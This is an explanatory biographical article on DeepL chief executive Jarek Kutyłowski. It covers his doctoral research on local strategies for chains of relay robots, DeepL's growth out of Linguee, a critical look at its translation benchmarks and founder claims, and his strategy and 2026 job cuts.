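# Jarek Kutyłowski: his career from computer science research to leading DeepL

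## Who is Jarek Kutyłowski, and what did he study?

Jarosław "Jarek" Kutyłowski is a Polish-born computer scientist and the chief executive of DeepL, a machine translation company in Cologne. He earned his doctorate in Paderborn, in north-west Germany, in 2007, with a dissertation about teams of mobile robots. In 2012 he joined the company behind Linguee, an online dictionary, and led the team that built DeepL Translator, which launched on 28 August 2017. The company renamed itself DeepL that year, and he has run it since July 2019.

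DeepL sells translation and writing software, with free versions for anyone and paid ones for companies. In *DeepL*, a February 2025 interview with Amit Chowdhry (2025), Kutyłowski described its products: a text translator, a writing assistant, an interface that lets customers build both into their own websites and programs, and DeepL Voice, a speech translator for meetings released in November 2024. The translator started out as a neural machine translation system. Such a system uses a neural network, in effect a huge formula with millions of adjustable numbers, that learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. For example, one pair might be "Der Hund schläft" and "The dog is sleeping". During training, the network receives the German sentence and the English words so far, "The dog is", and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. It might give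 "sleeping" 20%. Because the human translator used "sleeping", the training program works out which way to shift each adjustable number to raise that probability, and shifts them all by a tiny amount. It repeats this for other words and sentence pairs, many millions of times, so the network learns to translate without anyone writing grammar rules or dictionary entries. To translate a new sentence, the trained network produces the English one word at a time, using the words already chosen to help predict the next.

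### Name, origins and first degree

"Jarek" is the everyday short form of Jarosław, and databases often replace the Polish ł with l, so he appears as Jarosław Kutyłowski, Jaroslaw Kutylowski and Jarek Kutylowski. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, gives both the Polish and the plain spelling and lists Paderborn and DeepL as affiliations.

Jarosław is most easily confused with Mirosław Kutyłowski, a professor of computer science in Wrocław who works on cryptography and privacy. Mirosław's dblp page, *Miroslaw Kutylowski*, also gives an affiliation with Paderborn's Heinz Nixdorf Institute, where Jarosław did his doctoral research. His university page, *Miroslaw Kutylowski*, lists algorithms for distributed systems among his interests. The two also wrote a 2005 paper together on digital watermarks. Since dblp lists nothing by Jarosław before that paper,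 an older computer science paper by a Kutyłowski is almost certainly by Mirosław, who completed his doctorate in 1985.

The public information about Jarek Kutyłowski's childhood comes from him, and there is no independent record to check it against. He told Chowdhry that he moved to Germany in sixth grade and had to start at a school whose language he didn't speak. Languages were "never my strong subject", he said, and his old teachers would roll their eyes at his present line of work. He liked computers because they let him solve practical problems without an engineer's training or a shed full of tools, and he would spend days at one building things for people to use. According to re:publica's conference biography, *Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, he began programming at ten. If both accounts are right, he was programming before he left Poland, since sixth-graders are older than ten. Although a childhood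 language barrier is a convenient story for the head of a translation company, there is little reason to doubt his account.

It is unclear where he took his first degree. At least one online profile of doubtful reliability names Wrocław as well as Paderborn. The entry for *Jaroslaw Kutylowski* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their supervisors, lists the Paderborn doctorate but no earlier degree. He certainly had connections to Wrocław. Besides the watermarking paper, he wrote one in 2006 with Paweł Lorek of Wrocław's Mathematical Institute, but collaborating with people there doesn't show that he studied there. The Wrocław degree could be genuine, or it could be a mix-up with Mirosław.

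### The dissertation: keeping a chain of robots short

The doctorate is much better documented. It is a Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences, and Friedhelm Meyer auf der Heide, a theoretical computer scientist at the Heinz Nixdorf Institute, supervised it. The 150-page dissertation, *Using mobile relays for ensuring connectivity in sparse networks* (2007), is in English.

Kutyłowski considers a wireless network spread over terrain so vast that parts of it will inevitably lose contact with each other. He proposes sending small robots into the gaps to relay messages. In the simplest version, a line of these robots connects a fixed base to an explorer that moves freely. Neighbors in the line must stay within radio range of each other, and the line should be as short as possible, because every bend uses relays that could be useful elsewhere. Without obstacles, the ideal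 is a straight line from base to explorer.

A central controller could work out the line and send each relay its position, but the explorer keeps moving, so each correction would have to travel by radio down the whole chain. Kutyłowski therefore looked for *local* strategies, in which each relay computes its next move only from what it can measure nearby. In the strictest version, a relay uses only its two neighbours' positions relative to its own. It has no map or compass and receives no messages about where the explorer has gone.

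In *Maintaining Communication Between an Explorer and a Base Station*, Dynia, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2006) proposed a very simple rule called Go-To-The-Middle. Every relay looks at its two neighbours, then all the relays move at once, each to the midpoint between the positions its neighbours held before the move. The researchers cited a very similar algorithm from 1990, but they could not find a strong worst-case guarantee of how well such a rule performs in the earlier work.

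In a small zigzag example of the rule, the base is at (0,0), the explorer waits at (4,0), and three relays start at (1,1), (2,0) and (3,1).

| Round | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Relay 3 | Chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 5.66 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 4.83 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (3, 0.5) | 4.47 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0) | 4.24 |
| 4 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0) | (3, 0.25) | 4.12 |

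In round 1, for instance, relay 2 has neighbours at (1,1) and (3,1), so it moves up to (2,1), while the relays on either side of it move down onto the line. This takes relay 2 away from its ideal position on the line, but the bumps halve every two rounds, and the length approaches 4, the direct distance.

Moving all the relays at once can't break the chain. After a round, each link between neighboring relays is the average of two links of the old chain. In the table, for example, the link from relay 1 to relay 2 after round 1 is the average of the old links from the base to relay 1 and from relay 2 to relay 3. If no old link exceeded the radio range, the average of two of them can't exceed it either.

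The rule's weakness is that it is slow on long chains. Dynia and colleagues proved that, with the explorer standing still, a chain of *n* stations (base and explorer included) has every relay within a distance ε of the straight line after at most 9*n*² ln(*n*/ε) rounds. The constant is larger than it needs to be for the five-station zigzag with ε = 0.1, where the formula gives about 880 rounds but the chain takes eight. The *n*² growth is real, however. Their proof treats one round as multiplying the list of the relays' distances from the line by a fixed matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the slowest-shrinking bend shrinks per round. For *m* relays, this eigenvalue is cos(π/(*m*+1)). With three relays it is 0.707, which explains the halving every two rounds. With a hundred relays it is about 0.9995, and the same halving takes some 1,430 rounds. This is because each relay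 in a long, gentle bow is already almost exactly midway between its neighbours, so the rule barely moves it.

A relay in a chain with *n* relays can be at most about *n*/2 radio ranges from the line. If it could see the whole scene, it could drive straight there in a number of rounds proportional to *n*. A relay that sees only its neighbours therefore needs roughly *n* log *n* times as many rounds, as Kempkes (2012) worked out in *Local strategies for robot formation problems*, a later dissertation under the same supervisor.

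The relays also have to keep up with the explorer as it moves. In simulations, Dynia and colleagues gave the relays a radio range of 5 units and sent the explorer in a circle around the base at 1 unit per time step. This is a difficult case because the target line keeps rotating, and the chain settled into a curve that trailed behind the explorer. To keep the chain's length within 1.5 times the direct distance, the number of midpoint rounds per time step had to grow in proportion to the circle's radius. On two more ordinary routes, a random walk and a snake-like sweep of the terrain, three rounds per time step were enough to stay within the same limit.

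In his next two papers on the problem, Kutyłowski looked for faster strategies. Dynia, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2007) presented one called Chase-Explorer in *Local strategies for maintaining a chain of relay stations*, at SPAA, a conference on parallel algorithms. According to Kempkes, it brings the relays to the line in a number of rounds proportional to *n*, which is as good as possible in the worst case. But all the relays need the position of the same station, each in its own coordinates, even when that station is far out of sight. Kempkes calls this "clearly non-local information", which seems right, and relying on it gives up most of what made the problem interesting.

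Kutyłowski and Meyer auf der Heide published a better strategy, Hopper, in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2009. In Hopper, the relays take turns. A run starts at one end of the chain and passes from relay to relay, and a new run starts every third round. On its turn, a relay either moves to the midpoint between its neighbours or hops over that midpoint to the other side. If its neighbours are close enough to reach each other directly, it merges with one of them and drops out of the chain. According to Kempkes, after a number of rounds proportional to *n*, the chain is at most √2 times the direct distance, or about 41% too long. The explorer can also walk at a constant speed however long the chain has become, which was not possible with Go-To-The-Middle on the circle.

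In exchange, Hopper is less precise, because the relays may never reach the straight line. The starting zigzag in the table is exactly √2 times as long as the direct distance, so it already meets Hopper's standard. Kempkes declined to rank Hopper against Go-To-The-Middle because Go-To-The-Middle will straighten some chains that Hopper cannot improve at all, given on the order of *n*² rounds.

This is the background to the main claim in the dissertation's abstract, that relays measuring only their neighbours' relative positions can maintain a chain longer than the best possible one "only by a constant factor". That factor doesn't grow with the size of the chain. The abstract doesn't name a strategy, but Kempkes cites the dissertation for an overview of all three, and Hopper is the one that fits this claim.

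The second part of the dissertation deals with multiple chains. Kutyłowski studied where to place them and which relays to assign to each, given several places where the network may break. Relays use energy when they drive from one chain to another, so he looked for assignments that keep the total energy use low. The algorithms in this part may take a global view, unlike the relays in the first part.

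Theorists kept working on the midpoint rule after he had left the field. *Convergence of local communication chain strategies via linear transformations* (2011) added a lower bound to go with the 2006 upper bound, showing that the rule itself is slow and that the slowness was not just a product of the earlier proof. It also showed that if each relay takes account of *k* neighbours on either side, the number of rounds falls by a factor of *k*². In *A Discrete and Continuous Study of the Max-Chain-Formation Problem*, Castenow, Kling and colleagues (2020) adapted Go-To-The-Middle to the opposite task of stretching a chain to its greatest length, motivated by robots that relay data out of caves on other worlds. Both papers come from Meyer auf der Heide's circle, so they are better evidence of lasting interest in the problem than of wide influence. Both are also theoretical, and treat robots as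 points that measure distances perfectly and never collide.

### His other papers, and the years before Linguee

The dblp bibliography lists ten publications by Kutyłowski from 2005 to 2012, including his dissertation. Four are about relay chains, and two are about the *k*-resource problem. The other four deal with robot teams that explore tree-shaped networks, radio broadcasting when stations cannot detect collisions, the watermarks already mentioned, and maintaining minimum spanning trees (the networks that connect a set of points with the lowest total weight) while the graph changes.

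The last of these generalises paging, the problem of choosing which data a computer keeps in fast memory without knowing what it will need next. Theorists judge an algorithm for such problems by its competitive ratio, the factor by which it can do worse than an algorithm that knows all the requests in advance. For *k* resources and *n* equally distant points, Bienkowski and Kutyłowski found a deterministic algorithm whose ratio grows with the smaller of *k* and *n*, and a randomised one whose ratio grows only with the logarithm of that number. If *k* and *n* are both a thousand, the randomised algorithm's ratio is around ten instead of a thousand, ignoring constant factors. The problem seems related to the energy question in the dissertation, which also involves moving a limited number of relays to where they are needed, but it is unclear whether one grew out of the other.

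His ten listed papers are on distributed algorithms and related areas of theory, and none is about language. Modern neural machine translation dates from around 2014, so he could hardly have studied it at Paderborn. The papers do show that he had solid training in algorithms and mathematical proof.

Little is documented about the years between Kutyłowski's doctorate, which the 2011 paper's bibliography dates to December 2007, and his arrival at Linguee in 2012. re:publica says he worked at "several tech companies" before DeepL but doesn't name them. The only company on record is andagon GmbH in Cologne, which dblp lists as a former or current affiliation without a date. The German Pavilion, an exhibitors' directory for the Web Summit technology fair, describes andagon's business as software test automation, quality assurance and test management tools. What Kutyłowski did there, and for how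 long, is not documented. His two journal articles, from 2009 and 2012, don't show what he did in industry, since both continue research he had begun at Paderborn.

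## How did DeepL grow out of Linguee, and who founded it?

Gereon Frahling and Leonard Fink founded the company that ran the online dictionary Linguee, and Kutyłowski joined it in 2012. Frahling had studied mathematics in Cologne and finished a doctorate in computer science at Paderborn in 2006, a year before Kutyłowski finished his. He then worked for Google Research in New York. He told the teacher and blogger Vanessa Prata (2010) that he had to write a lot of English there, and that online dictionaries rarely gave him the right word for his context. The web held millions of professionally translated texts, but he had no efficient way to search them, so he left Google to build one. Fink was a software developer who joined at Frahling's invitation, according to The Translation People's *Stuck for words?* (2010). Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Online translations at the touch of a button*,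 a profile from a German AI network, describes Frahling's partner as a school friend.

Frahling has given two dates for the founding of Linguee. He told Prata it was 2008, but in a 2013 interview with the start-up magazine Gründerszene, which an anonymous blog translates into English, he said it was the end of 2007. He was probably counting from different events. The idea and the first work date from late 2007, the company Linguee GmbH from December 2008, and the public website from April 2009. These dates fit the Gründerszene headline, in which the founders say they buried themselves in the work for 18 months. The Translation People date the German–English site to May 2010, which can't be right, because FinSMEs (2009) had already described it as working. At the time, Linguee had just raised money from BrainsToVentures, a network of private investors, to add Spanish, French, Portuguese and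 other languages.

### A search engine for existing translations

Linguee shows users existing translations rather than producing its own. When a user types in a word or phrase, the site displays sentences that contain it next to their published translations. A program called a crawler collects these by searching web pages for texts in two languages and splitting them into matching sentences. Frahling told Prata that this produced about a trillion sentence pairs, most of them useless because the translations were poor or came from a computer. A machine learning program picked out the 0.001% that looked like good human work, or about ten million pairs if his figures are right, and it improved as users rated the results. Editors also checked some 500,000 dictionary entries by hand.

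The site was free and funded by advertising. By the time of the Gründerszene interview, it had 14 full-time staff, handled more than five million queries a day, and had recently broken even.

Linguee had spent years collecting the sentence pairs that neural translation needs by the time the technology arrived. Its filter was arguably as important as the collection, because the web is full of pages that older programs translated, and a network trained on those pages learns the programs' mistakes. Andy Way, a machine translation researcher in Dublin, told Slator, a news site for the language industry, that training data has to be plentiful, of high quality, and close in subject to the texts people want to translate. Linguee's data did well on all three, since it covered many fields and included large amounts of professionally translated text from the European Union.

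When the translator came out, the company said it had collected over a billion translated texts and called this "an unassailable advantage" (Feldman, 2017, *Startup Launches Language Translator That Taps into Five-Petaflop Supercomputer*). That claim seems too strong, because Google also crawled the web and had far more money to do it with. Jost Zetzsche, who writes about translation technology for the American Translators Association, asked Kutyłowski in 2017 how much the careful selection of data contributed to the translator's quality, but got no answer.

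### From the filter to the translator

Little is known about how Kutyłowski came to join Linguee or about his first four years there. He may have known Frahling from Paderborn, but this is a guess. By the time the translator launched in August 2017, he was chief technology officer and led the team that built it.

The project began in 2016. In autumn 2017 Kutyłowski told Zetzsche that the company had only really thought of offering machine translation about a year earlier. TNW (2024) says he started work on DeepL in 2017, but this is probably a mistake, since it would leave less than eight months to build the system. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, Frahling had thought of a full-text translator years earlier, when the technology wasn't good enough. This needn't contradict Kutyłowski's account, since he told Slator in October 2017 that the company had "always felt" it could not catch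 up with the very large companies in statistical translation.

His reasoning makes sense given how statistical translation works. A program counts how often a phrase in one language lines up with a phrase in another, separately counts which word sequences are common in the target language, and then searches for the best-scoring combination. Companies improved these systems by counting more text and by adding components for word order and grammar. Google, which had launched its service in 2006, had a ten-year head start in both. Neural translation then made much of this machinery obsolete, because a single network replaced the separate components. Researchers were also publishing their designs, and by 2017 Facebook and others were giving away whole systems. A newcomer no longer needed ten years of accumulated components, though it still needed sentence pairs, computing power and good engineers.

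DeepL grew out of Linguee's work on checking the quality of its dictionary. Kutyłowski told Slator that the engineers first tried neural networks on these checks, found that the networks also worked very well for translation, and began pulling staff off other projects. Even after DeepL launched, the company had only 20 full-time employees, about half of them engineers, plus more than 500 freelancers, mostly translators, who helped check quality.

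The company kept the network's design secret, apart from a few hints. According to Slator, its early marketing material described convolutional neural networks, which are better known for image recognition. Google's first neural translator, from 2016, used a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and must finish each step before starting the next. A convolutional network computes a result for every word at once, each from a small window, such as the word and one neighbour on either side. The next layer combines those results in the same way, so each position draws on five words, and a third layer extends this to seven. All the positions in a layer can be computed in parallel, which suits graphics chips and speeds up training. It is unclear what DeepL added to this scheme. At the launch, Frahling spoke of "arranging the neurons and their connections differently", which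 is too general to identify the design because it could describe almost any new network.

The company used a computer in Iceland for training, because electricity there is cheap and renewable. According to NVIDIA, which made the chips, the computer contained Tesla P100 data-centre processors and GTX 1080 Ti cards, which are made for video games. The company said it could perform 5.1 petaflops, or 5.1 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, which would put it 23rd on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Some later coverage reported that it did rank 23rd. The list ranks machines on a test in high-precision arithmetic, and gaming cards are slow at this, so the rank is better treated as a rough comparison. It was still a lot of hardware for a company of 20 people. The company's only income at the time came from advertising on Linguee, although it also had outside investors.

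DeepL Translator went online on 28 August 2017 (Slator gives the 29th, when the press coverage began). It was free and translated between English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Dutch, for a total of 42 translation directions. Around the same time, Linguee GmbH became DeepL GmbH, and Linguee became one of its products.

### How good was it at launch?

The launch announcement was unusually boastful for a German company, and Zetzsche told Kutyłowski so. He replied that you have to be self-confident when you have good reason to be. The main reason the company gave was a blind test it had run on 100 sentences, each translated by DeepL, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Professional translators judged the results without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred DeepL's by three to one. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, the test covered translation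 from English into German, French and Spanish, and from each of these into English.

DeepL designed, ran and reported this test itself, and left out much of what an outsider would need to assess it. It is unclear whether "three to one" compares DeepL with each rival separately or with all three together. The judges chose DeepL about half the time on the first reading, with three votes out of every six, and three quarters of the time on the second. Slator also noted in 2021 that DeepL's comparisons exclude cases where several systems share the best translation. If the 2017 test did the same, and 60 of 100 sentences ended in a tie, 30 wins against 10 would be enough to give a three-to-one result. John Tinsley, who ran a rival translation company, told Slator at the time of the test that there wasn't enough information for anyone to substantiate the claims.

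The company also published BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human reference translation. According to the launch text in insideHPC's *German Tech Company DeepL Launches DeepL Translator*, DeepL scored 31.1 on a standard English–German test, compared with the previous record of 28.4 by Google's researchers. On English–French it scored 44.7, over three points above the record.

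This isn't a fair comparison of network designs. The 28.4 was the score of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published that June and trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs. DeepL had far more data, so its lead could have come just as easily from that as from the arrangement of neurons that Frahling credited. Kutyłowski told Slator that BLEU was reaching its limits, because it measures similarity to one human translation when there may be many good ones.

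Heiss and Soffritti, two linguists at the University of Bologna, were among the first outsiders to publish measurements of DeepL. Their 2018 paper, *DeepL Traduttore e didattica della traduzione dall’italiano in tedesco*, compared DeepL with Google on three Italian texts that already had good German translations.

| Italian text | Words (approx.) | DeepL, BLEU | Google, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial law from South Tyrol | 520 | 31.3 | 31.37 |
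| University web page on a social work degree | 561 | 22.83 | 25.63 |
| Manual for a water heater | 1,022 | 30.29 | 31.55 |

Google matched DeepL on the law and did slightly better on the other two. Heiss and Soffritti concluded that Google seemed to have caught up in this language pair since DeepL's launch. They were also unimpressed by DeepL's launch charts, in which a lead of less than six BLEU points was drawn as bars up to 25 times as long as the others.

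But their samples are tiny, and a difference of a point or two on 500 words means very little. They also found BLEU misleading in places. On the university page, where Google had its biggest lead, they judged two of DeepL's phrasings clearly better than Google's. One was "der Bürgerinnen und Bürger", which names female and male citizens, as German institutions usually prefer. The official version was worded so freely that a good literal translation was bound to score badly against it. They found DeepL promising enough to recommend that translation students learn to correct its output. The study is good evidence that the two systems were similar from Italian into German in early 2018, but it doesn't refute the blind test, which used other languages, other texts and human judges.

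DeepL did better in a larger test. In *TQ-AutoTest*, Macketanz, Burchardt and Uszkoreit used about 5,000 short German–English items, each built around one difficulty, such as an idiom or an ambiguous word. They checked only whether the system had handled that difficulty correctly, so a translation didn't lose points for differing from a reference translation. DeepL beat Google in 11 of 12 categories. Its lead was small in verb tenses, by far the largest category, where DeepL got 71.6% correct and Google got 69.0%. An older program built on hand-written grammar rules beat them both in that category with 83%. On the other 786 items combined, DeepL got about 79% right and Google about 68%. DeepL also made mistakes, such as translating "Kater", which can mean "tomcat" or "hangover", as "hangover" in a sentence about an animal lover.

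Macketanz and colleagues summed this up as "a little better than Google". That can be consistent with the three-to-one blind test result, because a preference test and an error count measure different things. If one system is slightly more natural on most sentences, judges can prefer it three times as often even though both are usually correct. The blind test result could be accurate for the sentences DeepL chose, but it isn't evidence for the claim in DW's subheading that the translator was three times as good.

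### Who is the founder?

In its launch announcement, the company called Frahling "founder and CEO" and Kutyłowski CTO. Outside coverage also credited Frahling. Slator wrote that the founder of Linguee had developed the translator, and DW wrote in December 2018 that a former Google employee, who must be Frahling, had founded DeepL.

Kutyłowski took over as chief executive in July 2019. Slator called him a co-founder at the time, but also wrote that Frahling had founded Linguee in 2009 and launched DeepL in 2017. Today Kutyłowski is usually described as the only founder. DeepL describes itself on its careers page as "Founded in 2017 by CEO Jaroslaw “Jarek” Kutylowski", and its legal notice also names him alone. Journalists, including those at TNW, have largely adopted this description. *“A grounded visionary”. DeepL founder Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, a profile on Porta Polonica, a site about Polish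 history in Germany, also calls him the "source of ideas".

DeepL hasn't always given 2017 as its founding year. For a 2023 event, it wrote that it "was founded in 2009 in Cologne under the name Linguee". By that account, Kutyłowski can't be the founder, because he joined three years later.

Whether the title is accurate depends on what "DeepL" refers to. If it means the legal company, the founders are Frahling and Fink. Linguee GmbH changed its name in 2017 but remained the same company, with the same employees, owners and website. It became DeepL SE in 2021, so the change of legal form can't explain a founding date of 2017 either.

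If "DeepL" means the translator, Kutyłowski has a strong claim, since he led the team that built it. People often call the leader of such a team a product's creator or inventor, and calling him its founder is a stretch but not absurd. DeepL soon outgrew the dictionary, and most of what the company now sells developed from his project. But Frahling is hard to leave out. He ran the company while it developed the translator, had apparently wanted to build one for years, and had designed the system that collected its training data. At the launch, Frahling explained the neural network to the press, while Kutyłowski talked about the computers.

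In a looser sense, DeepL is the new business that started inside the old one in 2016 and gave the company its new name a year later. Start-ups change direction like this, and the people who lead the change sometimes call themselves founders afterwards. This is probably the most charitable reading of "founded in 2017". It fits Slator's "co-founder" well, but not "founder" with nobody else named, because Frahling was the chief executive who backed the new business.

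Frahling's published interviews about founding Linguee date from before the DeepL translator existed, so they don't show how he would divide the credit for it. In July 2019, Slator reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as DeepL's head of research, with plans to "develop and improve AI solutions to translate and understand texts". Kutyłowski told Slator that the change would free the company's research talents to concentrate on the technology. Some accounts say only that Frahling left the company in 2019. If he did leave that year, he held the research post for less than six months.

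## What has he done as chief executive?

When Kutyłowski took over from Frahling in July 2019, DeepL was a small company with a very popular website. It had nearly 50 employees, about twice as many as at the start of the year, and offered nine European languages. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had bought 13.6% of the company about six months earlier, at an undisclosed valuation. According to Slator, deepl.com ranked as high as 29th among websites in Switzerland but had made limited progress in the United States.

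By early 2026 DeepL had just over 1,000 employees and a valuation of $2 billion. It concentrated on business customers. That May, Kutyłowski cut about a quarter of its jobs.

### From a free website to business customers

Linguee had relied on advertising for revenue. DeepL began selling subscriptions under Frahling, when it released its paid version, DeepL Pro, in March 2018. Subscribers can translate longer texts, and DeepL promises not to store what they translate. That promise matters to a law firm, which can't paste a client's contract into a website that might keep a copy. Kutyłowski told TNW in January 2024 that demand was usually strongest in text-heavy professions such as legal services.

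In 2019, business users liked DeepL's product, but many complained to Slator about poor customer service and a lack of customisation options for translations. Kutyłowski replied that the company was working on its service, though the product would always be important. DeepL was still adding customisation options in November 2025, when it launched a "Customization Hub" that gathers a company's language requirements in one place.

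He also expanded the range of languages. DeepL added Chinese and Japanese in March 2020 and thirteen more European languages a year later, for a total of 24. By January 2024 it offered 31. In November 2025 it announced more than 70 new languages at once, which took the total past 100. That jump probably reflects the switch to large language models, which learn many languages in a single network, so that plentiful Spanish text also helps with Aragonese.

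In 2021 DeepL changed from a GmbH, the usual German limited company, to an SE, a public company under European law. An SE needs at least €120,000 in capital and can move its registered office to another member state without dissolving. DeepL is public only in legal form, and its shares don't trade on any exchange.

In January 2023, DeepL raised money at a valuation of about €1 billion but did not disclose the amount. TNW reported an estimate of €100 million, while Sacra, which researches private companies, puts it at over $100 million and names the American firm IVP as lead investor. On 22 May 2024, DeepL announced another investment of $300 million, led by Index Ventures, at a valuation of $2 billion. If that valuation includes the $300 million, and all of that money bought new shares, the investors received 15% of the company.

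DeepL's customer numbers are hard to compare over time. TNW reported more than 20,000 business customers in January 2024, but TNW's *AI translation unicorn DeepL reaches $2B valuation with new $300M investment* (2024) reported 100,000 business users four months later. The company is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in that time, so it probably changed what it was counting. By June 2026 it was counting "business teams" and had more than 200,000 of them, but a single large company can have dozens of teams.

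### Revenue and profit

The most reliable financial figure, also the oldest, is DeepL's balance sheet total for 2021. Implisense, a German company-data service, took it from DeepL's published accounts, which put it at €39.7 million, up 84% from €21.6 million a year earlier. The total covers everything the company owned, including cash from investors, so it can't be used to estimate sales.

The evidence on revenue is weaker. Latka's *How DeepL hit $141.3M revenue and 500K customers in 2023* puts DeepL's revenue that year at $141.3 million, but Latka is a website that collects figures on software companies, so the number is best treated as an estimate.

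If the estimate of DeepL's 2023 revenue is about right, its $2 billion valuation in May 2024 was around 14 times that revenue, a price investors pay when they expect a company to keep growing fast.

It is unclear whether DeepL makes a profit. The answer matters, because a company that loses money depends on its investors' patience.

### His answer to large language models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could translate well, although OpenAI had not built it specifically for translation. In O'Brien's *‘2023 was a tough year’* (2023), Kutyłowski said that competition on quality hadn't changed, but the pace of innovation had. A month later he told TNW that DeepL's advantage was its focus on translation, which he called "one of the 100 side gigs" for Google. He said OpenAI also spread its effort over many tasks.

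By then DeepL was training its own large language models, and in July 2024 it released one tuned for translation. The 2017 system had learned from sentences paired with their translations. A language model also learns from ordinary text in one language, which is far more plentiful, and Kutyłowski told TNW that a lot of work goes into balancing the two. Training on translations helps the model stay faithful to the original, while ordinary text helps it write naturally. For example, to translate "Ich drücke dir die Daumen" (literally "I press my thumbs for you") as "I'll keep my fingers crossed for you", the model has to learn both what the German means and what people say in English.

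DeepL compared its new model with its old one in blind tests with linguists. Heise's *DeepL expands its offering and uses large language model for translations* reports a 1.7-fold improvement between English and both Japanese and Chinese, and 1.4-fold between English and German. If this means that the linguists preferred the new model 1.7 or 1.4 times as often as the old one, it won about 63% or 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. These are solid gains, but they don't show whether the new model was better than ChatGPT.

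DeepL next expanded into speech with DeepL Voice, released in November 2024, which at first showed translated captions during meetings. On 16 April 2026 DeepL launched a version that also speaks the translation. One program turns speech into text, DeepL's translator translates the text, and another program reads out the result. This lets DeepL reuse its best product, but any mistake in the first step, such as transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty", carries over into the next two.

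Delay is the harder problem in live speech translation. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben" ("I didn't sign the contract yesterday"), the words for "not" and "signed" come at the end. A system that starts speaking English after "den Vertrag" has to guess the verb, and one that waits falls behind the speaker. At the Paris trade fair VivaTech in June, Kutyłowski told Euronews (2026) that he wanted both sides of a business conversation to be able to speak their own language. He still thought people should learn languages, because of the cultures behind them.

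That month DeepL also took over the team and technology of Mixhalo, a San Francisco company that sends live sound to the phones of people at concerts, sports events and conferences. According to DeepL, Mixhalo can deliver audio to tens of thousands of listeners, and its co-founder Vik Singh puts the delay at 20 milliseconds. That figure covers only the transmission of the sound, so translation from German still has to wait for the verb. The deal also gave DeepL its first office in San Francisco, in what it calls its fastest-growing market.

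DeepL Agent, which became generally available in November 2025, fits less well with Kutyłowski's argument about focus. An agent is a program that takes an instruction, plans the steps and carries them out in other software. DeepL's is meant for tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer service, where it competes directly with the companies that make the largest general models. DeepL's collection of translations is little help in processing invoices. But many business customers already trust DeepL with confidential texts, which may be a better reason for it to enter this market.

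### Are specialised models really better?

Kutyłowski argued for his strategy on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026, saying that models built for one purpose can be more accurate, faster and cheaper than large general ones. He also said that companies increasingly use routers, which are programs that pick a suitable model for each task.

The arguments about speed and cost are convincing in principle. A language model typically performs about two arithmetic operations per word for each adjustable number it uses, so a model that uses 10 billion of these numbers needs about 20 billion operations per word, while one that uses 200 billion needs about 400 billion. On the same hardware, the smaller model will be much cheaper to run and usually faster. Speed matters in a live conversation, where a slightly worse translation can be more useful than a better one that arrives three seconds later.

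A smaller model's accuracy is more doubtful because it has less room for knowledge about the world, which translation sometimes requires. DeepL once confused a tomcat with a hangover, a mistake that general knowledge helps to avoid. A specialised model has to compensate with better translation data and more careful training.

The main evidence against DeepL on this point is *WMT24++* (2025), by Deutsch and colleagues, most of them at Google. They extended a standard translation test to 55 languages and dialects and found that general models, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, ranked above the dedicated translation services DeepL, Google Translate and Microsoft Translator across the languages tested. DeepL offered just over 30 languages at the time, so it could be tested on little more than half of the 55.

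The researchers used automatic scores and left human evaluation for later. Modern scoring programs are neural networks trained on human ratings. They are better than BLEU, which counts matching words, because they can give a high score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. But they can have the same weaknesses as the systems they score, and may rate a fluent sentence above a clumsier one that gets a technical term right. Developers can also use these programs during training, which raises the scores more than the quality. The test texts were news, literature, social media and speech, whereas many of DeepL's customers translate contracts and manuals.

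These are reasons to doubt the exact ranking, but they don't overturn the result. General models came out ahead in many languages, against Google's translation service as well. The study didn't measure delay or price, so it doesn't address two of Kutyłowski's three arguments. It is also from early 2025, and both sides have released several models since.

DeepL prefers to rely on linguists' judgements, as it has since the launch in 2017. For speech it cites a 2026 assessment by Slator, which it calls independent. By DeepL's account, DeepL Voice scored 96.4 out of 100 and failed 4% of the time, compared with a market average of 17%. Heise's *DeepL becomes real-time translator* reports that 96% of linguists preferred DeepL Voice to the tools from Google, Microsoft and Zoom. That is a much stronger claim, because a system can score 96 out of 100 and still be only slightly better than its rivals.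 Slator may have found both, or someone may have confused one with the other.

Either way, the comparison was with the translation features built into Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom. It is good evidence that a company holding multilingual meetings should consider DeepL. But Kutyłowski's argument depends on how DeepL would do against the best general speech models, which the comparison doesn't show. The routers he mentioned are a risk as well as an opportunity, because a customer with a router can drop DeepL as soon as another model translates better or costs less.

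### The job cuts of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 Kutyłowski announced on LinkedIn that DeepL would cut about 250 jobs out of just over 1,000. He called it the most difficult decision of his career. DeepL didn't say which departments would lose the most people, according to Heise's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*. Eurofound's *DeepL, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026), an entry in the EU agency's database of large restructurings, records that the cuts applied across the whole organisation and took effect immediately.

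Kutyłowski gave AI as the reason for the layoffs. In the statement quoted in Tech.eu's *German AI translation startup DeepL to axe 250 staff*, he wrote that AI was changing what work exists, who does it and how many people it takes. He said DeepL would move to smaller teams with more freedom to act. AI would handle the routine work, and people would contribute intuition and new ideas and take projects from start to finish. He would also lead a small working group to rethink how the company develops products, finds customers and works with them.

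He also insisted that the layoffs were not an emergency measure. Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce* quotes him saying that the right time to make them is "before you have to". Techzine was sceptical because companies often use AI as an excuse for layoffs, and it questioned whether AI could replace the employees' work so soon.

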